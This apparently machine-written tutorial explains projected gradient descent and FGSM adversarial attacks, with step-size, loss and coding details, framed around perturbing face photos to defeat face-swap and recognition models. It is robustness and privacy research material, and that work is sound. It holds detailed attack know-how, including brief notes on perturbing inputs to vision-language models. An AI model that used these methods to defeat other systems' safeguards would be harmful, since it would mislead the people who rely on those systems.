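# Projected gradient descent as an adversarial attack, and its use with random transformations to perturb face photos

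## What an adversarial perturbation is and why someone would add one to a face photo

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to cause a machine-learning model to make errors. The input is usually an image, and the change a faint pattern spread over all of it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named such altered images "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and made barely visible changes that caused it to label them "ostrich". Random noise is far less effective. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits that the digits were barely readable, 51% were still labelled correctly. Adversarial perturbations about one-sixteenth as strong reduced that to zero.

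Any procedure that computes such a perturbation is called an attack, whatever the motive. Projected gradient descent (PGD), one of the most widely used attacks, changes the image in many small steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit.

Researchers use PGD to measure robustness, which is how well a model works when someone deliberately alters its inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reports how much accuracy fell when the input images were perturbed for two open models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on the original images but lost less accuracy when they were perturbed, so higher accuracy on ordinary images did not mean greater robustness.

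The same procedure can also protect photos. Face-swap software can put one person's face into another person's video, and detectors help only after the fake exists. *Defending against GAN-based Deepfake Attacks via Transformation-aware Adversarial Faces* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2020) proposes perturbing photos before anyone collects them, so that a face-swap model trained on them works badly. Here, the protector is the person who perturbs their own photos, and the misuser is the person who feeds those photos to a face-swap, recognition or editing model. The usual vocabulary is confusing because the protector runs the attack, but Yang and colleagues call the misuser "the attacker" and the perturbation a "defense".

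*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) distinguishes obfuscation, where a person avoids a match with their own identity, from impersonation, where a person passes as somebody else. Someone who perturbs a face photo to protect it needs only obfuscation.

### Pixels, loss and the input gradient

A digital photo is a list of numbers. A colour image 299 pixels on each side has 268,203 of them, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and many programs then divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 8 on the first scale is about 0.031 on the second. Mixing up the two scales can make an attack 255 times too strong or too weak.

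A model's loss, L(θ, x, y), is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, where θ is the model's weights, x is the image and y is the correct label. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead. It uses the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which has one entry for each pixel value, showing how fast the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation computes this gradient as well as the one used in training, so an attacker who has the model can get all 268,203 entries from one forward and one backward pass.

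Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one expression:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attack is the inner maximisation, which searches for the perturbation δ, within an allowed set S, that makes the loss as high as possible. The outer minimisation trains a model to withstand the attack. Someone protecting a face photo does only the inner part, and starts by choosing S.

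### The budget, and whether people notice

Without a limit, the attack could replace the photo with anything at all. The limit is normally a bound on the size of δ, and two measures of size are common:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

The budget, ε, is the largest size allowed, and the ε-ball is the set of all images within that distance of the original.

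A value of ε means little without the norm and the scale. With ε = 8 under the ℓ∞ norm, on the 0–255 scale, a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. Every value in the picture may change by the full 8 at once, which on a screen tends to look like faint grain or mottling. In the 299-pixel image, a perturbation that changes every value by 8 has an ℓ2 norm of about 4,143. But an ℓ2 limit of 4,143 would also allow 88 pixels to change from black to white while the rest stayed the same, which anyone would notice.

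Studies disagree a good deal about how visible a perturbation of ε = 8 is in practice. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) showed 26 volunteers original and perturbed face photos side by side. The volunteers picked out the perturbed one 35% of the time at ε = 4, 60.8% at ε = 8 and 88.3% at ε = 16. Some of the 35% may be real detection, although Xu and colleagues attribute it to pure chance because the question had three possible answers. One of those answers, "both images are the same", was never correct, so a volunteer who saw no difference and said so scored zero.

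*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that 330 participants, who first saw an example of each kind of image, recognised perturbed bird photos more than 80% of the time at ε = 8. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a figure of only 27.4% for a different attack at the same budget. In a second, smaller test in that paper, ten participants flagged 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from another, both at a budget of 16. Visibility therefore depends on the pattern of the perturbation as well as the budget. For a face photo, ε = 8 is somewhere near the edge of visibility, and the change is easier to see with the original alongside.

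This is why a small norm is only a stand-in for "a person does not notice". *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that closeness in such a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives an example of why it is not necessary: a slight rotation changes many pixel values, but hardly anyone sees it.

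The best evidence that a small pixel norm is not sufficient to hide a perturbation comes from *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019). Participants increased the strength of a change to a picture until they could just see it. On a photo of a cat, changes to 288 red values scattered at random became visible at a median strength of 62. When the 288 values lay around the cat's eyes, the median was 37. At equal strength, the two perturbations have the same size under every pixel norm, yet people see the one around the eyes much sooner. Area also matters. A patch of 8 by 12 pixels became visible at a strength of 35, while one of 101 by 101 pixels became visible at 12. The analysis rests on three pictures and 42 attentive participants, but the differences are large. If human eyes draw attention as a cat's do, perturbations are hard to hide in a face. Smooth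 skin does not help either, since Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* that adversarial textures are most visible in smooth regions.

Sen and colleagues found that more elaborate measures, such as structural similarity and distances between neural-network features, also failed to match what people saw. *RAID* (2025), a set of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports two such scores for each budget but, on principle, does not call any of its perturbations imperceptible. Researchers keep the ℓ∞ norm mainly because it is simple to compute and enforce, and because others use it. Of the 32 papers Sen and colleagues surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, and half of those gave precedent as the reason. Someone protecting a photo is better off treating ε as a setting for the algorithm and judging by eye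 how visible the changes are.

### The fast gradient sign method

Once there is a budget, the simplest attack follows from one approximation. Close to the original image, the loss behaves roughly like a straight line in each pixel value. Writing g for the input gradient,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attack should make the sum on the right as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and +ε. Each term involves only its own δᵢ, so the terms can be maximised one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. Put together:

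x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Suppose three pixel values are 120, 64 and 200, their gradient entries are 0.02, −0.5 and 0.001, and ε is 8. The new values are 128, 56 and 208, and the predicted rise in the loss is 8 × (0.02 + 0.5 + 0.001), or about 4.2. Nearly all of that comes from the second value. The third moves just as far and contributes almost nothing, which is why FGSM noise covers the whole picture, including areas that hardly affect the output. (Under an ℓ2 budget the best step is ε · g/‖g‖₂, which does give more of the change to the pixels with larger gradients.)

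A shift of 3% per pixel can have a large effect because an image has so many pixels, according to Goodfellow and colleagues. If the average gradient entry has magnitude m, the predicted rise is εmn, where n is the number of values. This rise grows with n, while the ℓ∞ norm stays at ε. Random noise does much less because its effects on different pixels mostly cancel. With 268,203 values and gradient entries of equal magnitude, the FGSM pattern moves a linear model's output about 500 times as far as a typical pattern of random +ε and −ε does.

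For logistic regression, a two-class model whose output depends on one weighted sum of the pixels, FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation in the ε-ball. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. The error rate rose to 99% at ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale, a large change equal to 64 on the 0–255 scale. In one example they showed, a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to make GoogLeNet, a deep classifier of photographs, misclassify a photo.

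They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. That explanation has held up less well than the method. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the networks it examined were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, and that an image and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions. A full-size step can therefore land where the original gradient no longer describes the loss. PGD addresses this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one.

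### What the protector knows about the model

FGSM and PGD both need gradients, which are computed from a model. The literature sorts attacks by how much the person running them knows. In the white-box setting, that person has full knowledge. For Yang and colleagues, this means the protector has the misuser's model, its training scheme, and the photos of the other person in the swap. In their gray-box setting, the protector has either the model or those photos, and in their black-box setting, neither. The protector always has the photos that need protection. Other authors often define these settings by access to the model alone.

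In practice, someone protecting face photos is nearly always in the black-box setting, because they do not know who will collect the photos or what software that person will run. The standard solution is to use the gradients of a surrogate model, which the protector does have, in place of the unknown model's. This depends on transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one model also works on another.

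A perturbation computed for one model can also fool another, but less reliably. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations that made one small digit classifier wrong every time. A similar network with half as many units per layer then made errors on 20.3% of the same images, and a classifier of a different design on 2.7%. Stronger random noise produced error rates of 0% and 0.8% on those two models, so the perturbations did transfer to some extent. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest this happens because models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, and a perturbation only has to point roughly along the second model's gradient to raise its loss.

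In face swapping, a perturbation can work much less well on the misuser's model than on the surrogate. Lyu and colleagues tested TAIG, an attack designed to transfer well between models, and counted it as successful when the protected person was no longer the best match for the swapped face among 1,000 candidates. It succeeded 12% of the time at ε = 0.02 and 49% at ε = 0.05, where the noise was easy to see. A protector who tests only on the surrogate will greatly overestimate how well the perturbation works on the misuser's model.

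### How a face-swap model learns from photos

The face-swap program that Yang and colleagues studied is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of networks that train against each other. The generator produces faces. It has one encoder, which both people in the swap share and which compresses a face into a compact code, and a separate decoder for each person, which turns the code back into a face. During training, the program randomly resizes, crops and warps each photo of person A, and the encoder and A's decoder learn to rebuild the face from the altered copy. Person B's photos go through the same encoder and B's own decoder. A discriminator for each person receives real and generated faces and outputs the probability that a face is real. Training adjusts the discriminator D to separate the two and the generator G to defeat it:

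min over G, max over D of: average of log D(a) + average of log(1 − D(G(a)))

where a is a real photo of A. Further loss terms reward accurate reconstruction and sharp edges, among other things. To make the swap, the misuser runs B's face through the shared encoder and then through A's decoder, and gets A's face with B's expression.

If A is the protector, the perturbed photos enter this process as training data. Kilany and Mahfouz call this poisoning, as opposed to evasion, where the perturbed image is given to a model that is already trained. The perturbation has to remain effective after the photos are resized and warped, and it has to disrupt the model throughout training.

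Many newer face-swapping programs never train on the protected person. These programs, which Lyu and colleagues call subject-agnostic, can swap any face from a single photo, so protection against them relies on evasion. The protected person is the "target" in Yang and colleagues' paper but the "source" in Lyu and colleagues' paper.

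## How to write the projected gradient descent loop

Projected gradient descent repeats a smaller version of FGSM's step, from about ten to several hundred times. The loop fits in a dozen lines of code, but mistakes are easy to miss because a faulty loop still returns a slightly noisy picture that looks much like a successful one.

For a classifier and an ℓ∞ budget, the procedure is:

1. Choose the loss to raise, usually the cross-entropy of the correct label.
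2. Start at the original image or at a random point of the ε-ball.
3. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
4. Move every pixel value by the step size, α, in the direction of its gradient's sign.
5. Project: move any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the edge of the ε-ball.
6. Clip every value to the valid range, such as 0 to 255.
7. Repeat from 3 for a set number of steps, T, and keep the best image found on the way.

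If xᵗ is the image after t steps and Π stands for projection and clipping together, one pass through the loop is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

In pseudocode, with R as the number of runs:

```
best, best_loss = x, L(x)
repeat R times:
    z = clip(x + random(-eps, eps), 0, 255)   # random start
    repeat T times:
        g = gradient of L at z                # one entry per pixel value
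        z = z + alpha * sign(g)               # step
        z = clip(z, x - eps, x + eps)         # project, always around x
        z = clip(z, 0, 255)                   # valid pixel values
        if L(z) > best_loss:
            best, best_loss = z, L(z)
return best
```

For example, three pixel values might originally be (120, 200, 253), with ε = 8 and a step of 4. If the loop has reached (123, 194, 255) and the gradient there has the signs (+, −, +), the step gives (127, 190, 259). The first value is 7 away from its original, which is within ε, so it does not change. The second is 10 below its original, so projection raises it to 192. The third is only 6 above its original, but pixel values cannot exceed 255, so clipping lowers it to 255. The new point is (127, 192, 255). If the signs are the same next time, the first value reaches 128 and the other two do not change.

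The loop should return the best image it found rather than the last one, because a step can overshoot and lower the loss. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the PGD code in four popular Python libraries (CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6) returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model and the last one did not.

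A correctly classified image can have a higher loss than a misclassified one, so the loss alone doesn't determine which image is best. Suppose the first of three classes is correct. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give the right answer with a cross-entropy of 0.92, while 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give a wrong answer with a cross-entropy of only 0.80. Someone measuring robustness should therefore prefer any misclassified image to a correctly classified one, and use the loss to choose between images that are both misclassified or both correctly classified.

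### Where the method and its name come from

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced this loop as the "basic iterative method". They started at the original image, changed every value by 1 at each step on the 0–255 scale, and did the projection and clipping in one expression:

new value = min{ 255, x + ε, max{ 0, x − ε, z } }

Here x is the original value and z the value after the step.

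A year later, Mądry and colleagues pointed out that this is essentially projected gradient descent, a standard algorithm for optimisation within limits, and the attack is now known by that name. They also started it from random points in the ε-ball. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the two attacks are nearly identical apart from the random start, so running both on the same model adds little.

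The word "descent" is confusing because the attack raises the loss. Optimisation textbooks usually state problems as minimisation, and raising L is the same as lowering −L, so Mądry and colleagues described the attack as descent "on the negative loss function". The slides by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, use "descent/ascent" instead. In code, a plus sign in front of α raises the loss and a minus sign lowers it.

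### The step and the projection under each norm

The best small step depends on how the attacker measures its size. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every value should move by the full α in the direction of its gradient's sign, by the same argument as for FGSM, with α in place of ε.

The ℓ2 norm limits the straight-line length of the step d. The predicted rise in the loss is ‖g‖₂ · ‖d‖₂ · cos φ, where φ is the angle between the gradient g and d. With the length fixed at α, the rise is largest when the angle is zero, so the steepest step is α · g/‖g‖₂, the gradient rescaled to length α. For the gradient (0.02, −0.5, 0.001) and α = 1, the ℓ∞ step is (1, −1, 1) and the ℓ2 step is about (0.04, −1.00, 0.002). The ℓ2 step barely changes the two values with small gradients.

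Both rules discard the length of the gradient, which varies widely between images and models. Mądry and colleagues used the sign partly because it makes the step size easier to choose. Leaving out the sign can make the attack fail. Pintor and colleagues describe two defences whose developers tested them with a PGD loop that lacked the sign. For one, a detector of adversarial images, the raw gradients were too small for the attack to make progress, so the defended model appeared to keep 77% accuracy.

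The projections differ too. With δ for the difference between the current image and the original:

- ℓ∞: replace each δᵢ by min(ε, max(−ε, δᵢ)).
- ℓ2: if ‖δ‖₂ is greater than ε, multiply all of δ by ε/‖δ‖₂.

If δ = (3, 4) and ε = 2, the ℓ2 length of δ is 5, so the ℓ2 projection multiplies δ by 2/5. This gives (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2 and points in the same direction as δ. The ℓ∞ projection clips each entry separately and gives (2, 2), which points in a slightly different direction.

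Clipping to valid pixel values afterwards never breaks the budget, because the original image is already valid and clipping can only bring a value closer to it. Some programs clip only once, at the end, as does the pseudocode in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025), which covers attacks on models that answer questions about pictures. The finished image is valid either way, but a loop without clipping may compute gradients at invalid images, with pixel values such as 259, and the final clip then changes the image the loop optimised.

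### Choosing the step size and the number of steps

The right step size α depends on the number of steps T. A pixel value that starts from the original image needs ε/α steps to reach the edge of the ε-ball. A random start can put it near the edge opposite the one the gradient pushes it toward, so it may have to move up to 2ε. If α × T is smaller than that distance, some values cannot reach the edge they are pushed toward.

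*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports results for cybersecurity classifiers, which work on tables of numbers instead of pictures. PGD was weaker than FGSM with a step of 0.01 and overtook it only once the step reached about 0.05. The paper proposes setting α = ε/T. This is the smallest step that can move a value from the original to the edge of the allowed range in T steps, and the value gets there only if its gradient never changes sign.

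Most published settings are more generous. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps of ε/4 on small pictures of clothing, and the loss levelled off before the last step. The table compares this with other settings, and its last column gives α × T as a multiple of ε.

| Source | Images | ε | Step | Steps | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | ImageNet photos | 8 of 255 | 1 | 10 | 1.25ε |
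| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST digits | 0.3 of 1 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.3ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, in training | CIFAR-10 photos | 8 of 255 | 2 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, hardest test | CIFAR-10 photos | 8 of 255 | 2 | 20 | 5ε |
| Durgule | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 or 0.2 of 1 | ε/4 | 20 | 5ε |
| *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* | Inputs to a vision encoder | 8 of 255 | 1.2 | 500 | 75ε |

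Kurakin and colleagues set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. They wanted just enough to reach the edge at a manageable cost, so their numbers are a poor guide for anyone who can afford more. More steps did help Mądry and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos in ten classes, their model classified 50.0% of the perturbed images correctly after 7 steps and 45.8% after 20. (This percentage is the model's robust accuracy, and a stronger attack makes it lower.)

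A step can also be too large. Suppose the loss is highest when a certain pixel value is 122, and the loop has reached 120 with a step of 4. It then alternates between 124 and 120 without getting closer, because the sign rule does not shrink the step as the gradient shrinks. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) shows that such steps can fail to converge even on convex problems, the easiest kind to optimise.

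The best evidence on fixed step sizes comes from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They attacked 43 models trained to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations, using steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Steps of ε/4 with momentum most often produced the lowest robust accuracy. Steps of 2ε worked best mainly on models with gradient masking, whose gradients were uninformative.

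For ε = 8, a sensible first choice is a step size of 2 and between 20 and 100 steps. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the first number was too small. For ε = 8 and a step size of 1, they put the number needed at under 100 or under 1,000, depending on the model.

### Automatic step sizes and momentum

Croce and Hein also designed a version that sets its own step size, called Auto-PGD or APGD. It starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole ball, and checks its progress at fixed points. In a run of 100 steps, these fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint the algorithm halves the step size if either of two things is true:

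- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After the step size is halved, the search resumes from the best image so far. Large early steps explore the ball, and smaller later steps refine the best image found.

APGD improves only modestly on a good fixed step. With cross-entropy loss, it reduced average robust accuracy over the 43 models to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the best fixed-step version. It beat all six fixed-step versions on 32 of the models.

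A larger comparison, *AttackBench* (2024), supports this. It ranks 102 attack implementations by how close they come to the smallest perturbation that any of them found, with 100 as a perfect score. None of the first-place attacks used a fixed step size. The basic iterative method, which does use one, still came third on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, scoring 94.6 against 97.6 for the winner, a form of APGD. A schedule is worth using if the library has one, but a well-chosen fixed step performs nearly as well.

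The APGD function in Torchattacks runs for 10 steps by default, while Croce and Hein used 100. The default may need to be raised, because 10 steps leave little time to reduce the step size from its initial value of 2ε.

Momentum means stepping along a running total of past gradients instead of the newest one alone. Each step multiplies the old total by a factor μ and adds the new gradient, so directions that keep recurring build up and those that flip back and forth cancel. Setting μ = 0 gives the ordinary loop. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong et al., 2017) introduced the method mainly to make attacks transfer better to other models. It found that ordinary iterative attacks transferred less well as the number of steps grew, and that momentum prevented much of this loss.

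*AttackBench* gives less reason to add momentum, since few of its best attacks use it, but the benchmark covers only white-box attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) also expect little difference between the basic iterative method, PGD and the momentum version when testing a defence. A protector who has only a surrogate model is in a different position, and can try momentum with little extra effort.

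### Random starts and restarts

A random start adds almost no computation and sometimes makes a failing attack succeed. The gradient at the original image can be misleading, especially if the model was trained on attacks that began there. For some losses, that gradient is zero. The attack in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* increases the squared difference between the encoder's outputs for the perturbed and original images. At the original image, this difference is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero. The sign of zero is zero, so a loop that starts there never moves. An attack on a face encoder with this kind of loss therefore needs a random start.

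Restarts repeat the run from new random points and keep the best result for each image. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that a single run usually finds a perturbation about as good as any other run's.

For some images, though, "about as good" is the difference between failure and success. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured how their most robust model held up:

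| | 1 run | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Twenty runs of 40 steps lowered the accuracy more than one run of 100 did, but they needed eight times as many gradients. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), one run of 100 steps left a CIFAR-10 model with 57.2% accuracy. Marius Mosbach, an outside evaluator, then tried 1,000 restarts of 100 steps on 1,000 of the test images and measured 52.9%. Part of that gap may come from the smaller set of images.

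Carlini and colleagues report that ten or more random starts have worked well in earlier research. That figure is for measuring robustness, where missing one adversarial image makes the model look safer than it is. Someone protecting photos wants a strong perturbation for each photo but doesn't need the strongest possible one, so extra computing time is probably better used for more steps or a better surrogate model.

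### Which loss to raise

An untargeted attack raises the loss of the correct label and succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack lowers the loss of a chosen wrong label, so the plus sign before α becomes a minus. Kurakin and colleagues added a targeted version because many of ImageNet's thousand classes are alike, and untargeted attacks often produced uninteresting mistakes, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Their version targeted the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

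Trying several targets in turn and keeping the best result is often a stronger attack than an untargeted one, even though the untargeted attack is easier in theory because any wrong class counts as success. Croce and Hein compared untargeted APGD, with five restarts, against targeted runs towards the nine most likely wrong classes. The targeted runs produced lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models trained on photographs, but the untargeted runs did better on most of the digit models. Someone protecting a face photo only needs to avoid a match, so they can start with the untargeted attack.

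The formula for the loss matters more than this choice. Cross-entropy has a weakness when the model is very confident. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit and written zᵢ, and then converts the logits into probabilities pᵢ. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + the sum over the other classes of pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

If the model gives the correct class a probability close to 1, then p_y − 1 and all the other pᵢ are close to zero, so the gradient is too. The sign rule still takes a full step when the gradient is small, but it takes no step when the gradient is exactly zero. When the correct logit is 110 higher than all the others, the other probabilities are smaller than the smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can hold. The computer rounds them to zero, and the attack stops changing the image.

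A margin loss avoids the conversion to probabilities. The version that Croce and Hein call the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, is

CW = (largest logit of any wrong class) − z_y

The CW loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the CW loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 10, 6 and 2, with the first class correct, the CW loss is −4 and the DLR loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 changes the CW loss to −400 but leaves the DLR loss at −0.5. DLR needs at least three classes.

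One model in their tests looked extremely robust against APGD with cross-entropy, keeping 89.48% accuracy, but it kept only 0.49% against APGD with the DLR loss and five restarts. Most models showed far smaller differences.

In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) used cross-entropy for APGD's initial gradient and DLR for the main loop. On one CIFAR-10 model, this lowered robust accuracy to 67.67%, compared with 70.28% for cross-entropy alone and 68.23% for DLR alone. Reversing the order made the attack weaker than DLR alone. Targeted APGD lowered accuracy to 67.29% but took seven times as long (1,938 seconds versus 276).

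These formulas assume a classifier with a list of labels. For models that produce a face or a code instead of a label, the attacker needs a different loss, but the rest of the loop stays the same.

### What the loop costs

Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the model, which is what FGSM needs in total. The cost of PGD is therefore the number of steps times the number of runs, and for a targeted attack, times the number of targets:

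- a single run of 20 steps costs 20 gradients per image;
- nine targets with 100 steps each cost 900;
- the strongest MNIST attack by Mądry and colleagues, 20 runs of 100 steps, cost 2,000;
- Mosbach's evaluation cost 100,000.

Keeping the best image adds almost no computation, because the forward pass for the next gradient already computes the current image's loss. Only the final image of each run needs an extra forward pass.

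The amount of computation an attack uses also affects comparisons between attacks. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report that APGD under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. The *AttackBench* paper suggests a likely cause, which is that the weaker version made five random starts by default and the stronger one made one. Under a fixed limit on the number of passes, the extra starts used up the passes before the attack could look for smaller perturbations. It is therefore worth checking the defaults before trusting any implementation.

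### Common coding faults

Projecting around the current image instead of the original is a serious mistake and an easy one to make. In the three-pixel example, the loop would accept 190 for the second value because it is within 8 of the current 194, although it is 10 below the original 200. A step of 4 can never leave a ball of radius 8 centred on the current image, so this projection does nothing. After 20 steps, a value could be 80 away from its original. The success rate will look excellent because the attack is using up to ten times its budget. In Python this can happen by accident, because `z = x` gives one array two names, so changing z in place also changes the stored original.

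Many image generators use a third pixel scale, from −1 to 1, instead of 0–255 or 0–1. A budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale becomes 16/255, or about 0.063, because the range is twice as wide as on the 0–1 scale. Using the 0–1 figure of 0.031 here halves the budget. The clipping limits must change too, because clipping a −1 to 1 image to 0–1 turns every dark pixel mid-grey.

Many classifiers also expect normalised input, where the program has subtracted an average from each colour channel and divided by a standard deviation, often around 0.23. A change of 0.031 then becomes about 0.14. It is safest to treat normalisation as the first layer of the model, so that the loop handles only ordinary pixel values. Durgule avoided the problem by not using normalisation.

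Saving the image can remove part of the perturbation. Ordinary image files store whole numbers, so a value of 127.4 becomes 127, and any change smaller than half a unit disappears. This matters little at ε = 8, but at ε = 1 much of the perturbation can be lost. Converting to integers can be worse than rounding, because many programs drop the decimals. A value that should be 128 but is 127.9999 after being divided and multiplied by 255 then becomes 127. It is better to round explicitly before converting, and to save in a lossless format such as PNG.

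The loop should use floating-point numbers throughout. In 8-bit arithmetic, 255 + 4 wraps around to 3, so a white pixel turns almost black before the clipping line can catch the overflow.

PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, adds each new gradient to the stored one unless the program clears it, which amounts to unintended momentum. If the model is left in training mode, parts of it may also be switched off at random, so the gradient varies from one pass to the next without any benefit.

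Checking the saved file will reveal most of these faults. The largest difference between the reloaded picture and the original should be no more than ε, and for an ℓ∞ attack with enough steps it should normally equal ε. The model's loss on the reloaded picture should also be close to the value computed in the loop.

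## Why many small steps usually beat one large step, and how to spot a weak run

When the attacker has the model, a correctly written PGD loop nearly always finds a stronger perturbation than FGSM does for the same ε. FGSM uses one gradient to step to the edge of the ε-ball, while PGD recomputes the gradient after each step, so PGD's advantage depends on how much the gradient changes inside the ball.

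If the gradient does not change at all, FGSM is already perfect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that FGSM finds the strongest perturbation whenever the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball. (It is even enough that no gradient entry changes sign, because each pixel value then has one best direction throughout.) In real networks the gradient does change, and a more accurate formula for the loss includes this:

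L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g·δ is the sum g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, which FGSM maximises. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast each gradient entry changes as each pixel value changes. FGSM ignores the last term, the curvature. If every value moves by ε, the predicted gain g·δ is proportional to ε and the curvature term to ε², so doubling ε doubles the predicted gain but roughly quadruples the error in it.

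### An example with two pixel values

Suppose an image has only two values, and the attack may change them by a and b, each between −1 and 1. The loss is

L = a + b − 3ab

Raising either value alone increases the loss, but raising both together lowers it, because of the term −3ab. The gradient is (1 − 3b, 1 − 3a).

At the original image, (0, 0), the gradient is (1, 1), so FGSM raises both values by the full budget, to (1, 1). Based on the gradient, the loss there should be 2, but it is actually 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. This is below the starting loss of 0, so the attack has improved the model's answer.

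PGD with a step of 0.25 avoids that mistake but gets stuck. From (0, 0) it moves to (0.25, 0.25) and then to (0.5, 0.5), where both gradient entries are −0.5. It steps back to (0.25, 0.25), where both are positive again, and alternates between the two points forever. The best loss it finds is 0.3125. Because a and b start out equal, every step changes them by the same amount, and they stay equal.

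A random start breaks the tie. From (0.2, −0.1), the same loop reaches the highest loss in the square in six steps:

| Step | Position (a, b) | Loss | Gradient signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.20, −0.10) | 0.16 | +, + |
| 1 | (0.45, 0.15) | 0.40 | +, − |
| 2 | (0.70, −0.10) | 0.81 | +, − |
| 3 | (0.95, −0.35) | 1.60 | +, − |
| 4 | (1.00, −0.60) | 2.20 | +, − |
| 5 | (1.00, −0.85) | 2.70 | +, − |
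| 6 | (1.00, −1.00) | 3.00 | +, − |

The gradient entry for b changes sign after the first step, so PGD reverses b's direction. FGSM cannot do this because it takes only one step. From the same random start, it would move to (1, 0.9), where the loss is −0.8. Even with random starts, PGD falls into the same kind of endless cycle from about 12% of the starting points in this square, which is one reason to run the attack more than once.

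The budget decides whether any of this matters. If a and b may change by at most ε, FGSM from (0, 0) reaches a loss of 2ε − 3ε². The highest loss in the square is the same until ε passes 1/3, and 3ε² after that:

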